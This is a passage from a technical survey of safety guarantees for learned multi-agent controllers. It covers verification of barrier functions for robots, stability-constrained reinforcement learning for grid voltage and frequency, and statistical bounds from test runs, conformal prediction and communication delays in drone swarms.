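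Training samples can also support a proof if they are dense enough. If the left-hand side of the inequality is at least 0.02 at a sampled state and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it is non-negative everywhere within 0.02 of that state. For two robots in a plane, relative position and velocity are four numbers. If each ranges from 0 to 1, a grid of 50 values per number, or 6.25 million states, puts every possible state within 0.02 of a sample. With three neighbours there are 12 numbers, and the grid needs about $2 \times 10^{23}$ states. The robots' goals add more dimensions, because the policy's actions depend on them.

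Neighbours also enlarge the network to be verified. With ten neighbours, the barrier function in GCBF+ has about 13,000 hidden units. The inequality contains the actions of the agent and its neighbours, and a policy network of similar size computes each action from that agent's own surroundings. The total is about 160,000 units if each of these agents has ten neighbours, and about 570,000 if each has twenty. The attention weights add products and exponentials, which a solver for linear cases can only approximate.

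Zhang and colleagues did not verify their networks, and they describe a formal proof that GCBF+ always keeps the system safe as "difficult, if not impossible". Their runs with 1,024 agents therefore tested an unverified certificate. A complete proof would have to cover neighbourhoods of up to 120 agents. Describing a neighbourhood of that size takes 480 numbers, even in the two-dimensional model with four state variables per agent. Engineers could reduce that number by considering only the nearest few neighbours, but they would then need a separate proof that the omitted neighbours cannot cause a collision.

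## Stability guarantees for voltage and frequency control

For some voltage and frequency controllers, engineers can prove before training that every neural network the learner could produce is stable, so they do not have to verify the trained network. This is possible because fairly simple equations describe how the grid connects the controllers. Researchers derive a Lyapunov function by hand and let the learner choose only among controllers for which that function proves stability.

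Stability here means that the state returns to a target, such as the nominal voltage. A Lyapunov function $V$ proves this if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the state is back at the target. Showing only that $V$ never rises is not enough. If $V$ meets these conditions and also grows without limit as the state moves away from the target, the proof covers every starting state.

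### Two inverters on one line

A feeder is the network of lines that supplies customers from a substation, and each connection point on it is a bus. For a feeder without loops, a common approximation of the voltages is

$$v = Rp + Xq + 1,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the active and reactive power at each bus and 1 is the nominal voltage. The entry $X_{ij}$ is the rise in voltage at bus $i$ per unit of reactive power at bus $j$. It is larger when the two buses share more of their route from the substation, so inverters far out on the same line affect each other strongly.

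Suppose each inverter measures its own voltage error $e_i$ and lowers its reactive power by $k e_i$ at every step. The errors then evolve as

$$e_{\text{next}} = (I - kX)\,e.$$

If a single inverter has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a gain of $k$, each step multiplies its error by $1 - 0.5k$. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires $k$ to be between 0 and 4. At a gain of 3 the factor is −0.5, so the inverter overshoots but halves the size of its error at each step.

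Now connect two such inverters with

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When both voltages are equally high, each inverter's correction also lowers the other's voltage, and the combined sensitivity is 0.9. Each step then multiplies the error by $1 - 0.9k$, so the gain $k$ must stay below 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 for the error to shrink. At a gain of 3, which was stable for each inverter alone, the factor is −1.7, and a 1% error at both buses grows to 14% in five steps.

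In general, a shared gain must stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$, where $\lambda_{\max}(X)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$. Ten inverters with the same sensitivities would need a gain below 0.49. A manufacturer could not find this limit by testing one inverter at a time.

### Restricting the shape of the controller

A fixed gain treats small and large errors alike. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, replace $k e_i$ with a neural network $u_i(e_i)$ at each bus. They prove that the target is locally exponentially stable, which means that small errors shrink by at least a fixed proportion per step, if $u_i(0) = 0$ and

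$$0 < \frac{du_i}{de_i} < k_i, \qquad \operatorname{diag}(k_1, \dots, k_n) \prec 2X^{-1}.$$

The symbol $\prec$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one is positive definite. For the two inverters, slopes below 2.22 at both buses meet this condition. One inverter may have slopes up to 3 if the other's stay below 1.37. Cui and colleagues choose the limits that maximise the product of the $k_i$, to give the learner the most freedom. In their three-bus example, this permits slopes up to about 7.3 at one bus and 1.5 at the other, whereas a shared limit would be 2.0.

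Within the linear model, a simple Lyapunov function extends the result to errors of any size. Let $V(e) = e^\top X^{-1} e$. One step changes it by

$$V(e_{\text{next}}) - V(e) = -2e^\top u + u^\top X u.$$

The slope limits keep each ratio $u_i/e_i$ between 0 and $k_i$, which makes this change negative for every non-zero error. At a gain of 2, for example, $V$ falls by 36% per step for the two inverters.

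The Lyapunov function $V$ does not depend on the policies, so the stability guarantee also holds during training. In general, switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system. Here every permitted policy lowers the same $V$, so the inverters can update their policies between steps without losing stability.

The network enforces the slope limits through its structure. For positive errors its output is

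$$u_i(e) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(e - b_j), \qquad 0 = b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_m.$$

Each term starts to contribute once the error passes $b_j$, so the slope after the $l$-th threshold is $s_1 + \dots + s_l$. For instance, with a slope of 0.5 for errors up to 2% and 2 for larger errors, an inverter corrects small errors gently and large ones more strongly. A mirrored set of terms handles negative errors. The algorithm keeps every slope between 0 and $k_i$, so even an untrained network of this form is stable.

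### Stability without knowing the network

The slope limits depend on $X$, which an operator may not know. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by assuming that inverters act continuously. All voltages then converge to the permitted range if each controller does nothing inside that range and, outside it, responds more strongly as the error grows, with no upper limit on the response. The theorem requires $X$ to be positive definite, which holds for any feeder without loops whose lines have positive reactance, but the operator doesn't need to know the values in $X$.

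The premises are stricter than necessary. In continuous time, the quadratic function $V$ above changes at the rate $-2\sum_i e_i u_i$. This rate is negative whenever at least one inverter outside the range pushes its voltage toward the range and none pushes its voltage away from it. The response therefore need not increase with the error, and it can be bounded.

*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to controllers that act every $\Delta T$ seconds. The slope limit then applies again, as $\tfrac{2}{\Delta T}X^{-1}$. For the two inverters, the limit is about 2,200 per second at a thousand updates per second, but only 2.22 per second at one. Feng and colleagues argue that real inverters sample fast enough to meet the limit in most cases, so their network enforces only the direction of the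 slope.

Their experiments, however, use one update per second. At that sampling rate, the network's structure alone does not rule out an unstable policy during training, although the paper claims stability throughout. They check the slope condition for every trained policy, which is sound for those policies but requires $X$.

### Frequency control

Frequency differs from voltage in that the generators' own motion matters. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, model each bus by its phase angle $\delta_i$, which is its position in the alternating-current cycle, and its deviation $\omega_i$ from the nominal frequency:

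$$M_i\dot\omega_i = p_i - D_i\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\delta_i - \delta_j).$$

Here $M_i$ is inertia, $p_i$ is the net power supplied, $D_i$ is natural damping, and the sum is the power that flows to other buses. If each $u_i$ increases with the local frequency deviation, it acts as extra friction, and the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable for any inertia and line values. The Lyapunov function resembles mechanical energy, with a kinetic part for differences in speed and a potential part for differences in angle.

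According to the theorem, the system also recovers from every state in which connected buses are less than 90 degrees apart, however large the frequency deviations, but the proof does not establish this. It shows that $V$ decreases while the state is inside that region, but the state can leave the region before it settles. Two generators with a large enough difference in speed will swing past 90 degrees and may fall out of step. The proof covers only starting states in a sublevel set of $V$ that lies wholly inside the region.

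A stable grid can still settle away from its nominal frequency. If a grid loses 5% of its supply and its controllers and damping together respond with 50% of rated power per hertz, the frequency settles 0.1 Hz too low. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* leaves slower controls to correct this offset. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) removes it by applying a monotone network to an accumulated error at each bus, with averaging between buses so that they share the control effort at the lowest cost.

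### Results on test grids

All four studies compare their controllers with linear control in simulation. Linear control with a suitable gain has the same stability guarantee, so these comparisons measure the speed and cost of recovery. The last column shows the results of training controllers without the stability constraint.

| Study | Test grid | Stable learned controller compared with linear control | Learning without the constraint |
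|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 56-bus feeder in California, 5 inverters | Recovery in 32.0 steps instead of 48.4; 33% less reactive power | Voltage outside its limits at the end of 30–40% of scenarios |
| Cui and colleagues, voltage | 33-bus feeder | Average cost of 0.36 instead of 0.44 | Unstable, with large oscillations |
| Feng and colleagues | 13-bus and 123-bus feeders, single-phase and three-phase | Recovery time 23.6% shorter; cost 26.7% lower | Often failed to stabilise the voltage |
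| Cui and colleagues, frequency | 39-bus New England grid, 10 generators | Average cost 11% lower | Unstable, with large oscillations |

A controller can perform well on average and still be unstable. Shi and colleagues tested DDPG, a common learning algorithm, in 500 scenarios. It took an average of 42.9 steps to restore the voltage, which looks better than linear control, but they stopped every run after 100 steps. If 30% of the runs failed and counted as 100 steps each, the others recovered in about 18 steps on average. DDPG, which had no stability constraint, was therefore probably faster than the stable controller when it worked, but it failed in a large minority of cases.

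Training performance can be just as misleading. In the frequency study, the unconstrained controller's cost settled during training, yet the controller was unstable in use. Cui and colleagues explain that training can check only a finite number of runs. Their runs also lasted only two seconds each, which may be too short to reveal a slowly growing oscillation.

The theorem assumes a controller at every bus, so it does not fully cover the 56-bus test, which had inverters at only five. The same argument shows that the voltages at those five buses converge, but it does not cover the other 51. In a further test with recorded solar and demand data, every bus had a controller and the voltages quickly returned to their range. However, those controllers acted every six seconds, while the theorem assumes continuous action.

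### When the premises fail

The voltage theorems assume that lines lose no power. This matters little near the nominal voltage, and engineers can allow for a known error. If the true sensitivities could be 10% higher than $X$, for example, the two inverters should keep their gain below 2.02 instead of 2.22. When Feng and colleagues simulated the full nonlinear equations with voltages starting 5 to 15% away from nominal, their controller was stable in every scenario. These results support the approximation for the simulated feeders but don't prove that it holds for others.

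For frequency control, line losses are a more serious problem because no explicit Lyapunov function is available for a grid with losses. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) trains a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function and penalises controllers that violate its conditions. This reduced costs by about 19% compared with linear control, while training without the penalty reduced them by 14%. As with the learned barrier functions for robots, the penalty does not prove stability because it is applied only at sampled states.

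An operator may also change the topology by opening and closing switches. If a change doubles the reactance of the lines that feed the two inverters, $X$ doubles and the highest stable gain falls to 1.11, so a gain of 2 becomes unstable. Cui and colleagues assume that operators can estimate $X$ from smart-meter data, perhaps once a day, so a switching operation between estimates can invalidate the gain limits. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) studies control without this assumption, and *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) studies how inverters can learn gains from local data.

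Stability in frequency control also depends on the grid, a dependence that continuous-time analysis hides. In continuous time, any increasing controller is stable, but one that updates every 0.1 seconds can overcorrect and become unstable. On a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 5 seconds and no other damping, the controller's slope must stay below four times rated power per hertz. With an inertia constant of 1 second, the limit falls to 0.8 times rated power per hertz.

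Saturation can limit either how much an inverter changes its reactive power in one step or its total reactive power. The quadratic proof still holds under the per-step limit, since a capped correction still points in the right direction. The voltage theorems do not cover the limit on total reactive power. If each of the two inverters can absorb at most 0.05 units, together they can lower each voltage by at most 4.5%. If a disturbance raises both bus voltages by 10%, they stay 5.5% too high until the disturbance ends.

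### Stable voltages can still break their limits

A stable controller can push a healthy bus outside its limits. Suppose the limits are ±5%, the gain is 2, and a disturbance leaves the first inverter's voltage 7% too high and the second's exactly right. One step gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 7\% \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -5.6\% \end{pmatrix}.$$

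The first voltage is now correct, but the second has fallen below its limit. $V$ has dropped by 36%, as guaranteed. After another step, both voltages are within their limits, though the first is 4.5% too high. No controller that reacts to measured voltage could have prevented the initial 7% error, because it can act only after the voltage has changed.

In theory, voltages may also never return to the permitted range, because the theorems for controllers that do nothing inside that range guarantee only that voltages approach it. Suppose a single inverter halves the distance between its voltage error and the 5% limit at each step. Starting from 7%, the error falls to 6%, 5.5% and 5.25%, but never reaches 5%. If the controller instead acts until the error is down to 4%, halving the distance to 4% at each step, the error falls from 7% to 5.5% and then 4.75%, so the violation ends after two steps.

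Feng and colleagues bound the recovery time by adding a minimum slope, which makes $V$ fall by at least a fixed fraction per step. This also limits the effect of repeated disturbances. At a gain of 2, the combined size of the two errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) shrinks by 20% per step. If new disturbances add at most 1 percentage point per step, a combined error that starts within 5% stays there, because $0.8 \times 5\% + 1\% = 5\%$. The stability proof therefore guarantees safety only if the disturbances are also assumed to be limited.

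*Real-time Voltage Regulation in Distribution Systems via Decentralized PV Inverter Control* (2018) seeks this kind of guarantee without reinforcement learning, by designing the inverters' controllers offline to respect voltage limits and inverter capacity despite uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, 2021) proposes reinforcement learning with constraints or barrier functions for emergencies in which operators would normally disconnect customers.

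Communication can prevent one inverter from disturbing another. If the two inverters share their measurements and know $X$, they can apply $u = X^{-1}e$, which removes both errors in one step without pushing the healthy bus below its limit. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) addresses how to design stable controllers for whatever communication links a grid has.

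Safety filters and backup controllers, which Jin also describes for power grids, can invalidate the stability proof because the proof applies to the final command, which they can change. Suppose a filter doubles every correction once the voltage error exceeds 4%. With a learned gain of 2, the effective gain becomes 4, and a 5% error at both buses becomes −13% at the next step.

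## Statistical guarantees from test runs

A proof may not cover the system that engineers deploy. Garg and colleagues rate learned certificates and constrained MARL as having safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. Engineers can also test the finished policies and calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This requires neither the equations of motion nor an analysis of the neural network. The central assumption is that test runs and later runs come from the same distribution.

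### What a test without violations shows

Suppose that a policy violates a safety rule in each run with an unknown probability $p$, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

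After 1,000 test runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on a policy's violation probability per run is 0.3%. A policy with a higher violation probability would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the tested policy is below the limit. A single violation in 1,000 runs raises the limit to 0.47%.

A run with ten robots counts as one sample, not ten, because the robots affect each other. A policy selected for its test results needs a fresh test, because it may have passed by chance. Suppose engineers train 20 policies that each violate the rule in 0.3% of runs, and test each one 1,000 times. There is a 64% chance that at least one policy gets through its 1,000 runs without a violation.

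The limit also applies only to the mix of situations tested. If one run in 100 starts in a crowded layout, 1,000 runs include about ten such starts, and the limit for crowded layouts alone is 26%. The 1,800 collision-free episodes of Gadipudi and colleagues support a limit of 0.17%, but only for their mix of policies and tasks.

### From runs to hours

Functional-safety standards set much stricter targets. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes its four safety integrity levels and two reliability measures: the probability of failure on demand and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

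The probability of failure per demand suits protection systems that have to act at most once a year. According to the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, this probability must be below 0.1 at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and below 0.0001 at SIL 4. By the $3/N$ rule, a test would need about 30 failure-free demands to support SIL 1 and 30,000 to support SIL 4.

A controller that keeps robots apart works continuously, so the hourly measure applies. At level 3, the rate must be below one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the 95% upper limit on $\lambda$ is again about $3/T$. A test would therefore need 30 million failure-free hours, which is about 3,400 years for one system or 34 years for 100 identical ones. A test of 1,000 ten-second runs with two robots lasts less than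 three hours. If no violations occur, the 95% upper limit is about one violation per hour, roughly ten million times the level 3 limit.

Engineers normally calculate such figures. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers add the failure rates of all components in a safety function and compare the total with the limit. If a sensor, a computer and a brake fail dangerously 3, 4 and 2 times per hundred million hours, the total of 9 is just under the level 3 limit of 10.

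This calculation works for random hardware faults. Lundteigen notes that reliability assessments cannot always include systematic faults, such as software errors, so the standard also requires measures to avoid and correct them. A learned policy's mistakes resemble systematic faults, because no part wears out and the same situation can produce the same wrong action every time. Adding up component failure rates therefore does not give a failure rate for the policy. The calculation is easier for a simple emergency stop that works independently of the policy.

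### Pairs and fleets

A fleet of 100 robots has $100 \times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ pairs. If each pair has a violation probability of 0.0001 per run, adding the probabilities gives an upper bound of 49.5% for the fleet. The true figure is 39% if the pairs fail independently and 0.01% if they all fail in the same runs. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, engineers would have to show that each pair's probability is below about 0.000002, which takes 1.5 million failure-free runs even if one test can represent all pairs.

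Testing the whole fleet is much more efficient than testing pairs of robots. After 300 failure-free runs with all 100 robots, the upper limit on the fleet's failure probability is 1%, regardless of how the robots' failures are related. The result holds only for that fleet size and those conditions. Testing two robots alone does not establish how likely a pair is to fail within a fleet, because a third robot can force two others together.

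A safety rate averaged over robots cannot replace a count of safe runs. In a fleet of 100 robots, a 99% average could mean that every robot was unsafe in one run out of 100, or that one robot was unsafe in every run.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. Suppose robot A predicts robot B's path. Engineers record 99 runs and give each a score, here the largest distance between B's predicted and actual positions during the run. They sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the margin. The premise is that the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most 10%. For $N$ runs and a permitted miss probability $\alpha$, the margin is the score with rank

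$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The guarantee holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, because larger errors lead to a larger margin. If agent A keeps this margin from agent B's predicted path, it avoids B in at least 90% of runs, provided that a plan with that much room exists. Coverage, the share of runs in which B stays within the margin, can understate safety because B may leave the margin in a harmless direction.

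Strict targets need many runs. For $\alpha = 0.0001$, the formula requires at least 9,999 runs, and with that minimum number, the margin is the largest error in any run.

The basic guarantee averages over all the sets of runs that engineers might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give too small a margin. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, add a limit $\delta$ on the chance of this happening. With 300 runs and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, they use the 278th smallest score instead of the 271st. A suitable rank exists only if

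$$\delta \ge (1-\alpha)^N,$$

which is the formula for failure-free tests again. For a miss probability of 1% with 95% confidence, it requires 299 runs.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a learned model of the equipment. It puts error margins around the model's predictions and calculates which states the system could reach within a fixed number of steps. If all these states are in the safe set, the policy is safe over that period at the chosen confidence level.

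### The scenario approach

The scenario approach extends the idea to decisions with several adjustable numbers. Engineers sample $M$ scenarios, such as disturbances or starting positions, and choose the best decision that is safe in all of them. The theory then limits the probability that a new scenario makes this decision unsafe. In *On the probabilistic feasibility of solutions in multi-agent optimization problems under uncertainty* (2020), the chance that this probability exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most

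$$\beta = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{M}{j}\,\varepsilon^j (1-\varepsilon)^{M-j},$$

where $n$ is the number of variables each agent controls. The first term, $(1-\varepsilon)^M$, is the chance that a fixed policy passes a failure-free test. The other terms account for fitting the decision to the same scenarios that test it. With two variables per agent, a limit of 1% at 95% confidence takes about 630 scenarios instead of 299.

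Applying the standard theory directly would replace $n$ in the sum with the number of variables for the whole team. For 100 agents with two variables each, the number of scenarios required would rise to about 22,500. The 2020 result avoids this growth for the class of problems it covers.

The usual theory of the scenario approach requires a convex problem, in which any average of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. Choosing the weights of a neural network does not generally meet this condition, so researchers use the approach to choose simpler objects. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) uses it to choose the coefficients of a barrier function, which takes fewer samples than using a more general statistical bound. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*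 (2026) extends the guarantee to unlimited time by bounding the chance that the system safely reaches a target set in a finite time, and relies on the system staying in that set afterwards. Neither method is specific to multi-agent systems.

The probability in such a guarantee applies to the distribution from which the samples were drawn. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) draws initial conditions and parameters uniformly, so a limit of 1% means that at most 1% of uniformly drawn cases lead to a transition that loses safety faster than the certified rate. If real runs mostly start near the edge of the safe set, the share of such cases could be much higher.

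The period a guarantee covers also matters. *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions* (2024) draws new scenarios at every step and limits the chance of a violation at the next step to $\varepsilon$. This takes at least $\rho/\varepsilon - 1$ scenarios, where $\rho$ is the maximum number of scenarios that can determine the solution at once. With $\rho = 2$, a limit of 1% per step needs 199 scenarios. If we bound the risk over a whole run by adding the per-step limits, a limit of 1% over 500 steps requires $\varepsilon = 0.00002$ and 99,999 scenarios at every step.

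### When agents react to one another

When agents react to each other, changing one agent's policy can invalidate the data behind all these limits. If robot A passes 1,000 tests while robot B always gives way, the 0.3% limit holds only for that pair of policies, so it no longer applies once B's operator installs a new one.

The safety margin itself can have a similar effect. If A keeps a larger distance from B's predicted path, B reacts to A's new behaviour, and A's prediction errors no longer follow the distribution from which engineers calculated the margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) measured this effect in simulations of two and three vehicles that plan a few steps ahead and predict each other's paths with neural networks.

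Binny and Dixit compared a single calibration with repeated calibration, in which they deployed the new margin, recorded new runs and recalculated the margin. Both methods used 1,000 calibration runs in total. A third version also retrained the predictor in each round. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the larger test. A run counted as a success if the main vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

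| Vehicles | Calibration | Missed predictions (target) | Collisions | Main vehicle's deviation from its path | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | – | 43.0% | 0.12 | 57.0% |
| 2 | Once | 0.3% (15%) | 0% | 0.63 | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 12.35% (15%) | 0.5% | 0.32 | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% (15%) | 1.5% | 0.29 | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margin | – | 35.2% | 0.17 | 24.5% |
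| 3 | Once | 40.4% (10%) | 2.3% | 0.65 | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 11.0% (10%) | 1.0% | 1.04 | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 0.49 | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration produced a margin so large that the main vehicle strayed far from its path and sometimes reached a deadlock. With three, the margin was too small, and the vehicles left their predicted regions four times as often as permitted. Engineers therefore cannot assume that old data will produce margins that are too large rather than too small.

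The collision figures for two vehicles come from 200 runs each. Zero collisions in 200 runs is still consistent with a collision probability of 1.5%, so these runs do not show which calibration method is safest. Binny and Dixit also count each missed prediction separately, whereas their theorem limits the share of runs with any miss at a given prediction distance. If the misses are spread over many runs, a miss rate of 12.35% could mean that far more than 15% of runs contain a miss.

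### Recalibration and bounds for a limited shift

Repeated calibration has a guarantee only at a fixed point, where using the new margin no longer changes the data. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if each change in the data leads to a smaller change in the next round. In the test with three vehicles, however, the margins settled after four rounds and began to change again when the rounds continued without retraining. A stopping rule based only on small changes can therefore end calibration at an unstable point.

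Another reply is to allow for a shift of limited size. If no event's probability changes by more than $\eta$ between testing and deployment, then

$$\Pr(\text{violation after deployment}) \le \Pr(\text{violation in tests}) + \eta.$$

An allowance of $\eta = 1\%$ for the shift raises a limit of 0.3% to 1.3%. When violations are rare, the allowance can be larger than the limit from the test.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, express the allowance as a distance. They recalibrate after every policy update and choose a new margin $r_{\text{new}}$ that satisfies

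$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|.$$

Here $q$ is the margin calculated from the latest runs, and $\kappa$ is an upper bound on how far other agents' paths can shift per metre of change in the margin. In a simulation with one controlled drone and five others, the first margin was 8 metres, $q$ was 1.31 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The smallest acceptable margin was then $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres. Reducing the margin immediately to 1.31 metres would have ignored how the other drones might react. After several more rounds, the margin settled at about 1 metre.

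In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, both versions of this method kept coverage at the 90% target. Coverage fell to near zero when margins were based only on the first calibration. Recalibrating without an allowance for the shift also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, but coverage recovered once the margin stabilised. In the drone test, no method had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned together to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little. Testing a team that trained together may therefore not show how its policies would behave with unfamiliar agents.

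The theory behind the drone test also has gaps. The proof of convergence requires $\kappa$ to be below one third, but the test used 0.6, although the margin still converged. To cover all five neighbours, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate a margin for each and use the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each neighbour separately but not for all five together. If each neighbour left its predicted region in 10% of runs, and no two did so in the same run, at least one would leave in half of all runs. Measured coverage stayed above 90%, but a guarantee for all five together would require a score based on the largest error among them in each run.

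Cherenson and Panagou use such a joint score. For each type of robot, they take the largest error in a mission, or a lower-ranked one if the requirement lets some robots exceed the margin. Robots in the same mission may depend on each other in any way, because each mission contributes only one score per type. These exceptions weaken the guarantee for an individual robot. If four of five robots must stay within the margin in 90% of missions, a randomly chosen robot is guaranteed to do so in only $0.9 \times 4/5 = 72\%$ of missions.

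In simulations of six drones carrying a load together, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The margins were cautious, with the heavy drones' margin for errors in lifting force falling only from 1.5 to 1.48 newtons. In another test, ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles. Coverage fell below the target when Cherenson and Panagou left out the allowance for the shift. The drones' coverage also fell below the target when each one updated its own margin without accounting for changes in the others' margins.

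Bounding the shift requires some of the modelling that statistical tests were meant to avoid. For the load-carrying drones, Cherenson and Panagou derive the bound from the control rules and assumed limits on the force errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let engineers estimate the sensitivity from data, but an estimate can be too low. Both methods also need a safe initial margin. Collecting new data is also risky. In the car and pedestrian simulation, each round used 1,000 runs, so a 10% miss rate permits about 100 misses per round.

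Reweighting old runs can reduce the need for new ones. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives more weight to recorded behaviour that is more likely under the new policy. Reweighting cannot supply information about actions that the old policy never took. Long runs are also difficult because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, that run has a weight of 1,024, and a few such runs can dominate the calculation.

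Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts the margin during operation, widening it after misses and narrowing it when misses are rare. It can adapt to shifts of unknown size, but such methods typically guarantee only the average miss rate over a long period. They can therefore meet a 10% target even if all the misses occur in the weeks after a policy update.

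## Unreliable communication, wrong models and uncooperative agents

A limit based on test runs holds only while deployment resembles the tests. Proofs also depend on conditions, four of which recur across methods: agents have timely information about each other, the model covers the machines' real dynamics, sensors measure the state accurately enough, and every other agent follows the policy that the proof assumes.

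Limits on expected cost and limits from test runs require only that conditions such as message delay stay the same as in training and testing. If a team of agents trained and passed its tests with messages arriving half a second late, the data already include the effect of that delay, and only a change in the delay undermines the result. Shields, barrier functions and learned certificates are more vulnerable to communication and model errors because they derive the permitted actions from the current state. If that state is wrong, they can permit a dangerous action.

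### Late messages

Suppose two robots approach each other at a closing speed of 4 metres per second, and each acts on the other's position from 0.25 seconds earlier. The true gap can be 1 metre smaller than the data indicate, so robots that need 2 metres to stop with current information now need 3. Three metres is enough only if their speeds have not changed since the last message. If the other robot may have accelerated at 2 metres per second squared since then, the closing speed could be 4.5 metres per second, and the required separation rises to 3.6 metres.

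The age of information depends on how often agents send messages as well as on transmission time. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tested learned driving policies on one-tenth-scale cars. Messages took 10 to 20 milliseconds to arrive, but the cars sent only five per second, so the information could be 220 milliseconds old just before the next message arrived. Smith and colleagues put the transmission delay of production vehicle networks at 50 to 200 milliseconds. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each get 5.6 metres closer in 200 milliseconds.

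Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, measured the effect of delayed information on a barrier filter in simulation. Swarms of 25, 50 and 100 drones fly through a gate 2.3 metres wide. Their velocities come from a plan computed in advance, and the filter corrects them. A learned policy could supply the velocities instead. The drones take turns on one radio channel, so the information gets older as the swarm grows. At 5 milliseconds per turn, a full round of 100 drones takes half a second.

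No drone collided in 250 runs with rounds of up to 125 milliseconds. With rounds of 250 milliseconds, 7% of the drones collided in swarms of 25, 48% in swarms of 50 and 95% in swarms of 100. There were no collisions at any swarm size when the delay was removed and the measurement noise kept, so the delay caused the collisions. Garg and colleagues rate shielding methods, including barrier functions, as safe in practice as well as in theory, but these results show that their safety in practice depends on the network.

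Adding the extra distance that the delay requires can cause more collisions. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues raised the filter's minimum separation from 0.7 to 0.9 metres, the share of drones that collided in swarms of 50 rose from 48% to 72%. Drones crowded in front of a narrow gate had no room for wider spacing, so the filter had to relax its constraints more often, and it did so where the drones were most tightly packed.

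Prediction worked better, with each drone estimating its neighbours' current positions from their earlier messages. The table gives the share of drones that collided and the number that reached the goal per second. Collisions do not stop a drone in this simulator, so the arrival rates of unsafe swarms are inflated.

| Source of neighbours' positions | 50 drones, 250 ms: collided | Arrivals per second | 100 drones, 500 ms: collided | Arrivals per second |
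|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements without delay | 0% | 4.07 | 0% | 3.69 |
| Latest message, uncorrected | 48% | 3.94 | 100% | 3.67 |
| Line through the last two messages | 84% | 3.50 | 100% | 3.37 |
| Line fitted to the last four messages | 3% | 3.76 | 83% | 3.37 |
| Learned predictor | 0% | 3.66 | 9% | 2.73 |
| Shared routing plan | 92% | – | 100% | – |

The learned predictor reduced the larger swarm's arrival rate by about a quarter. It also adds its own error. With 50 drones and a round of 125 milliseconds, 0.4% of the drones collided when the predictor was on and none did when it was off. Mikołajczyk and colleagues therefore recommend switching it on only when the delay exceeds what the filter tolerates by itself.

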